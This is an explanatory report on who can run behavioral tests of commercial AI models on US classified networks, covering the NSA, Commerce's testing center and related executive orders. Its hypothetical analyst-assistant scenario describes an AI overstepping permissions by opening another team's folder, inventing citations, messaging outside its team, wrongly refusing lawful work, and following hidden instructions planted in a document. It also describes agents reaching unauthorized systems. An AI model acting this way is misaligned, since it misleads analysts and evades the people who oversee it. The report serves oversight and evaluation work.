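# Who can test the behavior of AI models on classified networks

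## What a behavioral evaluation is, and what a classified network changes

US military and intelligence agencies run commercial AI models, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, on networks that are not connected to the internet and that only people with security clearances may use. To grant a clearance, the government investigates a person and decides that they may see information up to a given level of secrecy. Most of the people who know how to test AI models work at companies, universities and nonprofits. Most of them have no clearance, so they may not enter these networks to check how a model behaves there.

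At least six groups are candidates to test the behavior of AI models on classified networks: the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and helps defend the government's secret networks; the Commerce Department's AI testing center; the Energy Department's laboratories; the agencies that use the models; the developers' own cleared employees; and independent assessors. Their supporters often misunderstand one another, partly because "evaluation" covers several different activities.

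### One test, from scenario to score

*NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the NSA's cybersecurity chief expects AI to speed up tasks that now take days or weeks. Suppose an intelligence agency gives its analysts an assistant built on a commercial model. The assistant can search files, open them, write drafts and send messages to other offices. Its standing instructions are to use only the files for the current case, to cite a source for every claim, and to send nothing outside the team without the analyst's approval.

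A behavioral evaluation puts a model in realistic situations to test whether it follows instructions, deceives, invents facts, oversteps its authority or refuses wrongly. The testers first write a scenario in which a bad choice is available and somewhat tempting. For example, an analyst asks the model for a two-page assessment, due in an hour, of whether a shipping company carries missile parts for a foreign government. The case folder holds forty documents, of which two give conflicting accounts of the cargo. A report that would settle the matter is in another team's folder, which the model can open only because someone set the permissions wrongly.

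Before running anything, the testers write down what counts as a failure: opening the other team's folder, citing a document that does not exist, presenting the disputed claim as settled, or messaging another office without asking. Refusing the job because it mentions missiles also counts, since the request is lawful and routine for this analyst.

The testers then load the scenario into an evaluation harness, which is software that presents scenarios to a model, runs its tools in a simulated environment, records what it does and scores the result. The model receives the request and calls a tool to search the files. The harness returns invented search results, the model opens a document, and the exchange continues until the model delivers a draft. The files are fake and the messages are not delivered to anyone, though ideally the model cannot detect this. Because a model can respond differently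 to the same request, the testers repeat the run, say 200 times. They also run variations, such as one with a relaxed deadline and one in which an analyst hints that the rules are flexible.

A few lines of code can search the log for any attempt to open the forbidden folder. Judging whether the draft overstates the evidence is harder, so testers often use a judge model, a second AI model that reads and scores records of the tested model's behavior. Judge models make mistakes, so a person who knows the work, here someone who has written intelligence assessments, checks a sample of the scores.

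Suppose the assistant opened the other team's folder in 14 of the 200 runs, or 7%. With this many runs, the true rate plausibly lies anywhere from about 4% to 11%. If the figure falls to 2 in 200 when the testers relax the deadline, they have learned that time pressure makes the assistant more likely to overstep. The agency can then fix the permissions, rewrite the instructions or take the problem to the developer.

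A model that passes every test may still fail in use. When a run of tests produces no failures, a statistical rule of thumb puts the upper limit on the true failure rate at about three divided by the number of tests. Zero failures in 200 tests is therefore compatible with a failure rate of 1.5%. At that rate, an assistant that handled 10,000 requests like those tested each day could fail 150 times a day.

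In October, the NSA, the Commerce Department's center and other agencies issued guidance on "control incidents", the more serious versions of this behavior, in which AI agents take significant actions, with real-world effects, that the user did not intend (NSA, 2026). Examples include agents that reach unauthorized systems, move sensitive data, or exploit a software flaw to gain access. These incidents can happen during testing as well as in use, which is a good reason to keep the harness's simulated tools well separated from real ones.

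### Two other kinds of test

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do at its best, for example in finding software flaws or helping to design a weapon, so testers may give it better tools, many attempts or extra training. The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (October 2024), usually called NSM-25, told the Energy Department to test models for nuclear risks this way, both as they came and, where appropriate, after further training or other changes that might improve their performance. A capability test of the invented assistant might check whether it could break into the other team's folder if told to, while the behavioral test checks whether it goes in without being told. Behavior can be good in a very capable model and bad in a weak one, which may still invent its sources.

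Security accreditation is the formal decision that a system may run on a government network, based on its protection against intrusion, leaks and outages. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* on national security systems (the computers that process classified information or support military and intelligence missions), an interagency committee sets baseline cybersecurity requirements for all of these systems and issues binding directives to their owners. An AI assistant that makes up citations could meet all of these requirements. Official wording can obscure this. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) has described the tools on its GenAI.mil site as "certified safe" for a category of sensitive but unclassified information. "Safe" there refers to the data people may put into the tools, not to how the models behave.

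The current presidential memorandum on AI in national security, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), mixes behavioral requirements with network engineering ones. It requires that AI systems be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", which are behavioral properties. A later sentence in the same paragraph requires testing and evaluation to assure confidentiality, integrity, reliability, availability and interoperability, which, apart from reliability, are network engineering concerns. An agency could probably do a great deal of testing under that sentence without checking whether its assistant oversteps.

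### What changes on a classified network

The US government labels information "confidential" if its disclosure could damage national security, "secret" if it could cause serious damage, and "top secret" if it could cause exceptionally grave damage. Officials also divide some intelligence into compartments, each with its own list of people who may see it. A classified network is a government network approved for secret or top secret information and closed to people without clearance. People who work with these networks call them the high side and call unclassified networks the low side.

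Commercial models mostly arrive through cloud computing, which the Pentagon rates on its own scale of Impact Levels. Level 5 covers sensitive unclassified information, and Level 6 covers information up to secret. Level 7 is common shorthand for top secret systems, although the Pentagon's long-standing public scale stopped at 6. A vendor that claims to be "at Impact Level 6" is therefore describing how the cloud is protected and what data it may hold, which is again a matter of accreditation.

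Many of these networks are air-gapped, meaning they have no connection to the internet or to less secure networks, so software and data enter and leave only by controlled transfer. To bring in files, including test software, staff scan and approve them, then carry them across on authorized media or send them through a specialized gateway. Taking files out is generally harder, because a reviewer must be satisfied that nothing secret is leaving. This affects a behavioral evaluation most after the test has run. If the test used real intelligence files, its transcripts are themselves classified, so an outside researcher cannot read them to check whether the scoring was fair.

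Testers also have to work in an approved location. Work with the most restricted intelligence happens in a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF), a room or building accredited for handling it. Staff ordinarily leave their phones and personal laptops outside.

Even a cleared tester in the right room may not be able to see the relevant files. Under the need-to-know rule, a clearance makes a person eligible for access, but someone responsible for the information must still agree that the person's job requires it. A tester with a top secret clearance might not be allowed to open the shipping case. This is a problem for testing because the most realistic scenarios would resemble real cases, and agencies restrict access to those.

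The model on a classified network may differ from the public version. A developer can revise its public product whenever it likes, but in NSPM-11 the White House told agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify a system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. The rule has obvious military reasons, but it also means the classified copy can lag behind the public one. When it does, a test of one version does not fully test the other.

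### Two jobs that share a name

Officials and reporters use "classified evaluation" for two different jobs.

In one kind of classified testing, called capability evaluation, testers use secret knowledge to find out whether a model has dangerous capabilities, usually before its developer releases it to the public. The test is secret even though the model may be intended for ordinary phones and laptops. Its questions might draw on nuclear weapons design, for instance, or on hacking methods that only the government knows. The worry is that a terrorist or a foreign state could use the model. Executive Order 14409 gives the NSA the power to designate "covered frontier models" on the basis of one such evaluation, a classified test of hacking ability.

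The other job, behavioral evaluation, is to test how a model behaves on the classified network where it is deployed. Here the secrets are the files, the tools, the users and their missions. The worry is that the government's own assistant will mislead an analyst or exceed its authority. Testing has to continue after deployment because the agency will keep changing the model's instructions, its tools and the data it can reach.

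Skill at testing a model before release is weak evidence of skill at testing it in deployment. A weapons laboratory with cleared physicists can judge a model's advice on a nuclear device, but its staff may not be able to write a convincing test of an intelligence assistant, and an intelligence agency may not let them see its case files. The developer can also send a model to wherever the secret questions are kept for testing before release, whereas testers of a deployed model have to go to where it runs.

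The two are easy to confuse because the same offices are involved in both. *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a June 2026 guide from Horizon, an organization that places technical experts in federal offices, describes several tasks of the NSA's AI Security Center. According to press reports cited in the guide, the center works with the Commerce Department on evaluations and lends expertise to an internal NSA and Cyber Command study of how to deploy commercial models safely on the most highly classified systems. Only the study is clearly about models in deployment, and studying how to deploy models safely is different from running a program that tests them.

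### Which models are already there

Public announcements identify some of the commercial models on classified networks. In November 2024, Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon Web Services announced that they would offer Claude to defense and intelligence agencies through a Palantir system accredited at Impact Level 6. In January 2025, OpenAI announced that it would put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory. In February 2026, the Pentagon broke with Anthropic over limits on military use of Claude, and OpenAI announced an agreement to supply models for the Pentagon's classified network.

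Horizon credits the Energy Department's supercomputers with being the first to host frontier models in classified settings. The Palantir announcement came before the Los Alamos one, so the order is debatable, though an announcement does not show that a system was running. NSPM-11 calls for the rapid adoption of models from several vendors, and the list has probably grown, but the full list for December 2026 is best treated as unconfirmed.

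### How NSM-25 divided the work

President Biden's NSM-25 is the clearest public attempt so far to decide who tests what. It made the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute the government's main point of contact with AI developers and assigned the classified work to agencies that hold the relevant secrets.

| Who | What they were to test | Setting | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce, through the AI Safety Institute | Hacking, biological, chemical and autonomy risks of models before release | Unclassified, voluntary | At least two models within 180 days |
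| NSA, through its AI Security Center | How far a model could assist offensive hacking | Classified | Ability to test within 120 days |
| Energy, mainly through the National Nuclear Security Administration | Nuclear and radiological risks | Classified and unclassified | Ability to test within 120 days; first evaluation within 180 |
| Energy, Homeland Security and Commerce | Chemical and biological risks | Classified | Plan within 210 days; Energy to start a pilot within 270 |
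| Any agency considering an AI system for national security use | Whether the system suits that use | Up to the agency | None in the testing section |

Agencies that tested models were to share their results with the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute within 30 days, subject to the usual protections for secrets. This gave Commerce something like a central role in the system, even for tests it could not run itself.

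Nearly everything in the table is pre-release testing for dangerous capabilities. Testing in deployment appears only in the last row, where the text explicitly leaves the evaluation of AI systems for the government's own national security use to the agencies considering that use, not to the institute. NSM-25 is a precedent for Commerce leading the unclassified work and staying out of the rest, so it is a mistake to cite it as a precedent for Commerce testing models on classified networks.

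An instruction to build a testing program does not show that anyone built one, and the earliest deadline fell in February 2025, a month after President Trump took office.

On June 5, 2026, Trump replaced this arrangement with NSPM-11, which rescinds NSM-25 and its associated guidance. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) described the change as a shift from putting cautious governance first to putting speed of adoption first. The new memorandum has no equivalent of the table above and does not mention Commerce. The White House gave the general duty of assurance to the whole "national security enterprise", which means the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and anyone else with a national security role. It also told the Secretary of War, acting through the NSA director, and the Director of National Intelligence to submit standard methods for testing and evaluation within 120 days,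 or by early October. These methods were to be published only "where appropriate".

NSM-25, which left deployment testing to the agencies using the models, is no longer in force. Those agencies may well still do this testing, since they own the systems and NSPM-11 makes agency heads accountable for lawful use. But NSPM-11 also provided for a classified annex and a new policy on AI in national security systems, each due within 90 days, so the public text may not fully describe how responsibilities are now divided.

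### From "artificial" to "super" intelligence

The names of these offices change in autumn 2026. On September 29, Trump signed an executive order to replace the term "artificial intelligence", and the White House announced it that day in a *Fact Sheet* (2026). Agencies are to write "Super Intelligence", or SI, instead in correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents.

The order changes the term that agencies use for AI. AI researchers generally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that surpasses the best human minds in almost every field. Giella (2026) explains in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the order instead uses the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals that people set. Even a simple forecasting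 program meets that definition. A new definition may follow. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* that the president's science adviser had 60 days to draft one for use in law.

Three of the renamed offices matter for testing:

- The Commerce Department's center began as the AI Safety Institute and then became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the name in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).
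- The NSA's AI Security Center is now the Super Intelligence Security Center, and NSA used the new name in its October guidance.
- The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office became the Super Intelligence Office on November 13, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). The department said that existing programs would continue, as Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026) reported.

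Usage remains uneven. Giella found both terms on the State and Energy departments' websites. *State Department orders 'super intelligence' wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026) describes the department's internal instructions, which extend the new wording to emails, speeches and job titles but leave legal language and historical records unchanged. A search for official documents on testing therefore has to use both sets of names.

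The renaming at the Pentagon came with a redesigned website. Experts who spoke to Vincent for *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (2026) urged the new office to share more with the public, as its predecessor had done.

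## The view that the National Security Agency should do the testing

Most people who know how to test AI models can't access classified networks, so one natural answer is to give the job to an agency that already works on them. Tens of thousands of military personnel, civilians and contractors work at the Fort Meade, Maryland, compound where the NSA has its headquarters. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) calls the NSA the only federal agency with both the skill and the people to red-team the best models, which means attacking them to find their weaknesses. VandeHei is a columnist and gives no figures for this claim, and people at the Commerce and Energy departments would probably disagree with it. But the NSA clearly has far more technical staff with security clearances than CAISSI does.

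The NSA also knows what foreign hackers do because it spies on them, and that knowledge could help it write better scenarios. In the invented shipping case, one of the forty documents might contain hidden instructions from a foreign intelligence service telling the assistant to send its draft elsewhere. A university researcher can guess how such a service would word the instructions, but an NSA analyst may have seen a real example.

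The NSA also has relevant authority. Its director is the National Manager for national security systems, responsible for their security across the government. The White House invoked this role twice in NSPM-11, when it ordered baseline AI security practices for national security agencies and when it ordered exchanges of AI data and models that staff on several separate networks could use. CAISI would have to negotiate access to each network, whereas the NSA already has a say in how agencies defend them.

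Classified computing gives the NSA less of an advantage than it seems to. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report from May, describes a chip shortage that kept the NSA, the CIA and other agencies from testing or using the newest versions of ChatGPT on their classified cloud networks. Those versions needed Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, which require liquid cooling and a lot of power. The White House approved a secret $9 billion request, subject to congressional approval, and moved $800 million to speed up purchases. Even with the money, officials expected a long wait for suitable data centers. The agencies also run their classified models mainly on Amazon's cloud, which other agencies can rent too.

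### The process in Executive Order 14409

Supporters can also point to a presidential order that puts the NSA at the center of model testing. Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on June 2, 2026, three days before NSPM-11. Section 3 gave the Treasury Department, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, 60 days to set up a way of reviewing powerful models before release. The process has five steps:

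1. The agencies build and maintain a classified benchmark, a secret set of tests of how well a model can hack.
2. A developer with a model in progress can ask the government whether it counts as a "covered frontier model".
3. The NSA director decides, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. Officials share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a developer may not see the full result.
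4. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that defenders of critical infrastructure can use the model early.

The section ends by ruling out any reading of it as authority for a mandatory license, preclearance or permit for new models.

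Under the order, the 30 days come before a model's release to trusted partners, which may happen well before its public release, though news coverage often describes them as a wait before public release. According to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*, an earlier draft allowed 90 days, and Trump rejected it hours before a planned signing. David Sacks, the investor and White House adviser who reportedly led the opposition to the longer period, welcomed the change because companies could take part without delaying their releases.

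Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a think tank, pointed out that a developer can decline the program but the NSA can label its model anyway. The developer cannot see or contest the benchmark behind the label, and the NSA both sets the standard and applies it.

The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) raises a different problem: nobody knows what happens if the 30 days run out before the testers finish, or if the testers and the developer disagree about a fix. The developer could apparently release the model anyway, at the risk of angering the administration. This matters less for tests on classified networks, because an agency that is about to install a model can keep testing until it is satisfied, even if the developer has already released the model.

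### The framework of August 2026

The White House finished the voluntary framework by its deadline at the start of August, according to an official cited in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). On August 4, officials went through it with executives from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies. They did not publish it, and Forlini (2026) reported that they had no plans to. The companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune (2026), but outsiders still do not know which models it covers or who the trusted partners are.

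The order allowed for a secret benchmark but did not make the framework itself secret, and policymakers had expected to see the details. In Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), a White House official said the government did not have to broadcast something to everyone just because it was unclassified. CAISI may also have stopped publishing its test findings, since the Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) refers to reports that officials had told it to stop.

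Most of what the public knows therefore comes from unnamed people who attended the meetings or heard about them. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), a covered frontier model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but the framework doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or a national security risk. The reviews may also cover more than hacking. *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* (2026), another New York Times report, published in The Philadelphia Inquirer, says officials told the executives that reviews would check whether new models could help make biological weapons, break into classified American systems, or break into the networks that control nuclear weapons. These would all be capability evaluations. The accounts of the meeting don't suggest that anyone would check whether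 a model deceives its users or goes beyond its instructions.

The framework leaves out open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify because their developers publish the models' internal numbers. One executive told the Times that leaving them out made no sense because they can be just as dangerous. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* that officials had told the industry they might add these models later.

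The gap is especially awkward for classified networks because open-weight models suit air-gapped systems. An agency can copy one in and run it without further contact with the developer. NSPM-11 directs agencies to adapt open-source technology as well as commercial products. The chief AI officer of US Cyber Command, the military's hacking and network defense command, told Sabin (2026), in *Future of Cybersecurity*, that the command meant to test and deploy the strongest models it could find, whatever their country of origin. A model could therefore reach a classified network without going through the NSA's benchmark. The NSA could still test it another way, but the framework gives it no particular reason to.

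The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the voluntary program also does not cover companies that decline to join. It adds that a government store of sensitive model details would be a tempting target for spies. Supporters of NSA testing see this risk as a reason to keep the store at Fort Meade.

It is unclear how much of the program was running by late summer. Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, told a conference in August that the agency wanted "access to all the models" and was talking with the leading developers. He did not name the companies or say whether any had handed over an unreleased system. Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* points out that "access" could mean using a model through a service the company controls, running a copy inside a government environment, or receiving one to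 test the security of classified networks. The NSA would need a copy in its own environment to test the model under the conditions in which analysts would use it.

### The testing methods due in October

NSPM-11 is more relevant because it concerns the AI that national security agencies themselves use. Section 5(f) requires the NSA and the Director of National Intelligence to provide standard methods for "Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation". Verification usually means checking whether engineers built a system to its specification, and validation means checking whether it does what users need. The methods must also cover the upkeep of high-security AI systems and "conformity verification", which presumably means checking systems against a standard.

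The 120-day deadline fell on October 3, 2026, but there is no confirmation that the two offices delivered the methods. The offices were to send them to the president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director for review, at whatever level of secrecy was appropriate. Publication was optional, so the lack of an announcement is only weak evidence that they missed the deadline. The October guidance on control incidents came out at about the right time, but the timing alone is no reason to treat it as the methods they were assigned.

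Would these methods test behavior? Section 5(f) does not list what they must measure. Elsewhere in the memorandum, though, the White House defines the four behavioral properties that it requires of AI systems:

| Property | Definition in NSPM-11, in brief | A test of the invented assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Performs as required, without failure, under given conditions | Does it cite only real documents, run after run? |
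| Robustness | Keeps up its performance in varied circumstances, including ones outside its intended use | Does it still follow the rules under a tight deadline? |
| Steerability | Its internal behavior can be shaped to pursue given objectives | If the agency forbids messages to other offices, does it stop sending them? |
| Controllability | People can monitor it and correct it | Can the analyst see it open the wrong folder, and stop it? |

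The tests in the right-hand column are illustrations that follow from the definitions. The public text allows the methods to cover all four properties, in which case the NSA would have helped to write behavioral evaluations for every national security agency. It also allows them to cover only the confidentiality, integrity and availability of systems, which is how the memorandum defines "AI security", and the NSA would then have written something closer to an accreditation manual.

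The memorandum also leaves open who will run the tests. The NSA and the intelligence director are to supply methods, but an agency could have its own staff apply them to its own assistant. The memorandum invokes the National Manager role for the baseline security practices but not for these methods, so the NSA's authority over other agencies' networks is a weak basis for claiming the right to test their models. A separate provision calls for an "AI test range for national security use cases" if Congress pays for it. The White House assigned several offices to plan the range, and the NSA director is only one of the officials they must involve.

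### The task force and the NSA's use of Mythos

The closest thing to a reported NSA project on models in deployment is a task force that Politico revealed in spring 2026. General Joshua Rudd, who leads both the NSA and Cyber Command, announced it to staff in an internal email. According to Gizmodo's *Pentagon Reportedly Plans to Adopt and Weaponize Latest Cyber-Capable AI Models*, which quotes the Politico report, the group's job is to study how the Pentagon can "safely deploy" leading models in all its missions, and to assess how Silicon Valley's models can be used on high-side systems that hold some of the most sensitive intelligence. The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks* adds that most of the technical expertise was to come from the NSA security center and that a Cyber Command officer would lead the group.

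All public information about the task force comes from that one Politico story, which relied on the leaked email and a few unnamed people. The task force still helps the case for NSA testing, since it puts the security center's experts to work with commercial models on classified networks. The word "safely" weakens that case, because a team could reasonably take it to mean protecting secrets and keeping out hackers, and never check whether the model invents its sources. The Decoder describes the purpose as speeding up deployment, and Gizmodo stresses the use of models as weapons. It is unknown whether the group has written or run any behavioral tests.

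The NSA has been gaining experience using one of the most capable models. Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026 and limited access to it because it is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. According to George Washington University's *The NSA's Continued Use of Anthropic* (2026), two sources told Axios within weeks that the NSA was using a preview version, although the Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk. In May the White House chief of staff authorized the NSA to continue using Mythos, partly because it could run on the agency's older chips. At the time, officials were finalizing a classified contract that would keep the model away from Americans' data.

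By August the NSA was using versions of Mythos, on what officials called an "experimental" basis, to test the defenses of US military networks and look for weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. Current and former officials also described tests of how well Mythos could break into highly protected foreign networks.

These reports use "tests" for two kinds of work. When the NSA uses Mythos against a military network, it is testing the network. When it measures how far Mythos can get into a foreign network, it is evaluating the model's capability. Neither is a behavioral evaluation, which would involve defining failure in advance, running the same scenario, say, 200 times and counting the failures. People who watch a model do this work for months will notice if it acts outside its target or makes things up, and what they learn could be valuable, but it doesn't measure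 how often the model fails.

In describing the safeguards, Kosiba said a human would always have to "double-, triple-check" the models' output and the agency's use of the technology for compliance with the law. This is a sensible rule for surveillance, but it gets harder to follow as an agent takes more steps between human checks.

### Reported reviews of particular models

In December VandeHei said that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes delays their release, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. If this is right, a process that the executive order calls voluntary works more like secret regulation. But VandeHei does not name the models, the tests they failed or the officials who made the decisions.

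The publicly known interventions in particular models came from offices other than the NSA. In June the White House's cyber and science offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners, according to a source for Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The same month, the Commerce Department's export control bureau told Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, the publicly available version. As a result, parts of the NSA temporarily lost access to Mythos 5, which suggests that the agency may not always have access to the models it is supposed to test.

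In the most recent episode, the worry was that models could help people break encryption. VandeHei reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISSI that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help to do this, and that the administration asked them to pause that work. *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the NSA did not say whether it had made such a request.

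None of this is a review of how a model behaves. No public report appears to describe the NSA checking whether a named model deceives, invents facts, oversteps its limits or wrongly refuses requests. The agency keeps so much secret that such reviews may well exist, but people who want it to do the testing cannot cite them as a track record.

The "Super Intelligence Force", which Trump announced on October 4, does not fill the gap either, because the job he described for it is outreach, not evaluating models. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it, and its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). The outreach is to consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations, infrastructure operators and AI companies, according to *Trump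 names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence Force'* (Fortune, 2026).

VandeHei thinks the NSA's hidden work on AI almost certainly influenced Trump's choice of Clayton, who oversees the intelligence agencies. This is a plausible guess about Trump's reasons, but it does not give the Force a testing role. Clayton has a testing role regardless, because section 5(f) of NSPM-11 makes the intelligence director jointly responsible for the testing methods.

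### Protecting a model and checking its conduct

The NSA's benchmark would reveal little about behavior. The assistant in the invented example needed no hacking skill to open the other team's folder, so a model could score near zero on the benchmark and still do the same. The benchmark helps somewhat in setting priorities. A model skilled at hacking can do more damage when it oversteps, so an agency might reasonably test the conduct of covered frontier models first and most thoroughly, though it would still have to write those tests.

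The agency's description of its own specialists also emphasizes protecting AI. The mission of the NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center*, according to its page, is to promote the secure development, integration and adoption of AI in national security systems and the defense industry. The center looks for vulnerabilities, works with industry and develops good security practices. General Timothy Haugh, then the NSA's director, said its value lay in protecting companies' intellectual property and defending models so that people use them properly (Clark, *AI Security Center Keeps DOD at Cusp of Rapidly Emerging Technology*). The Congressional Research Service sees the same emphasis in the administration's policy as a whole, which has moved from AI safety, such as aligning models with human values, toward protecting AI from outside threats.

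On its page, however, the center defines its field as protecting AI systems from "learning, doing, and revealing the wrong thing". Behavioral evaluations look for roughly the second of these, so a supporter could argue that such testing has always been part of the NSA's job.

The next sentence on the page narrows the claim to a set of practices that protect training data, models and their abilities from digital attacks, theft and damage. On this reading, a model learns the wrong thing when an attacker poisons its training data, does the wrong thing when an attacker manipulates it, and reveals the wrong thing when an attacker tricks it into leaking. The hidden instructions in the shipping document fit this definition very well, and the NSA may be the best-qualified agency in the government to test for them. The definition does not cover the assistant that opens a forbidden folder because its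 deadline is an hour away, since nobody attacked it.

The October guidance supports a broader reading of the NSA's mandate because it covers control incidents, which need no attacker. By putting its name to the guidance, the NSA has accepted that an agent's unprompted misconduct is partly its concern. The mandate therefore probably allows the NSA to test behavior if its leaders want it to. It is much less clear that they have built a program to do so.

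The NSA would need staff to do the testing. The Brennan Center notes that the executive order came without a plan for staffing the tests, and that a purge of the NSA's leadership in 2025 could make the work harder to coordinate. The agency's analysts could help write realistic scenarios about intercepted messages. They would know less about an Army supply office or a CIA station, and those organizations could refuse to show them the relevant files under the need-to-know rule.

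The NSA also has a stake in the results. Its senior officials argued for keeping Mythos when the Pentagon wanted to get rid of Anthropic's products, and one recently departed official said that giving it up would have been "unilateral disarmament". If a behavioral test found problems, the agency might have to restrict a tool it badly wants. The security center is part of the NSA's defensive cybersecurity mission, so it is somewhat separate from the people who use Mythos against foreign networks, but both groups report to Rudd.

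## The view that the Commerce Department's testing center should lead

CAISI has roughly the strengths that the NSA lacks. Its staff evaluate commercial models full time, and developers send it models before release. It runs no intelligence operations, so it would lose little if a model it tested did badly.

The center is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. On May 5, 2026, the center announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that, according to a spokesperson, the 2024 partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI continued under updated terms, bringing the total to five leading developers. By then the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs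 Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply versions with reduced safeguards or none. According to a March briefing by NIST (2026), such agreements also waive the usual terms of service so that testers can try to break through a model's protections. The NSA was still talking with developers about access in August.

OpenAI made a detailed case for this view in June, in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). It wants Congress to make the center permanent and, once the center has the staff, to require it to evaluate the most capable models before release. The center could recommend fixes but not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead without penalty. OpenAI also wants national security agencies to lend the center people and data for classified work, and wants the center to have access to classified computing,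 whether its own, another agency's or a commercial provider's.

OpenAI would be one of the companies evaluated, and a developer would benefit from an evaluator that cannot block a release and forfeits its review if it is late. The proposals on staff and computing make sense regardless of who made them.

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, gave another reason, which Zvi quotes in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*. Ball thinks that having a civilian agency test mostly in unclassified ways ensures that testing does not become a licensing regime. This argument is reasonable for models offered to the public, but weaker for models on a classified network, where the government is the customer and can turn down a product without licensing anybody.

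The administration is divided. Gold reported for CNN in *'It feels like early COVID'* that some officials wanted to route testing through the NSA. Others said that only CAISSI had the right staff and that the NSA's rules for sensitive information would complicate the work. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told CNN that CAISSI was essential for tests that only the government could do well, such as whether a model knows classified information and might leak it. But testers need to know the classified information to recognize a leak, so CAISSI would need help from the agencies that hold it. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let CAISSI and the NSA work together, in a June letter from his office.

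### "Unclassified evaluations" and "classified environments"

Two of NIST's public statements seem to contradict each other. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives the center a mandate to "lead unclassified evaluations" of capabilities that may threaten national security. Yet NIST wrote in its May announcement that the new agreements "support testing in classified environments".

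The mandate covers what CAISSI leads, while the agreements cover what developers allow the government to do with their models. A developer can let cleared government staff run its model in a classified facility without CAISSI being in charge there. NIST also wrote that evaluators from across the government may take part, and a separate line of the mandate has CAISSI coordinate with the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to develop and conduct evaluations. The most natural reading is that CAISSI leads testing on unclassified networks and, on classified ones, arranges access to models and helps the agencies that do the testing. NSM-25 divided the work in much the same way, and that division seems to have outlasted it.

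NIST did not say that anyone had yet tested a model in a classified environment under these agreements. It also did not mention the networks where analysts use the models. The surrounding paragraph is about testing for dangerous capabilities.

The public record does not show whether any of the 40 evaluations were classified. NIST wrote "more than 40 such evaluations" in its announcement, and "such" refers to the previous sentence, about assessing models before and after their public release. The announcement mentions classified environments two paragraphs later, but gives no number.

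### The TRAINS Taskforce

The center's best route to cleared people and secret data is a committee that it chairs, the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce. It announced the group in November 2024, in NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, with these founding members:

- the Defense Department, including the NSA and the Pentagon's AI office
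- the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories
- the Department of Homeland Security, including CISA
- the National Institutes of Health

According to NIST, participants came from more than 10 agencies by May 2026. In its March briefing, NIST had listed only the founding members, so part of the growth may come from counting offices such as CISA separately. The NSA was the only intelligence agency that NIST named at the founding, which left out the CIA, whose analysts would be obvious users of an assistant like the one in the shipping example.

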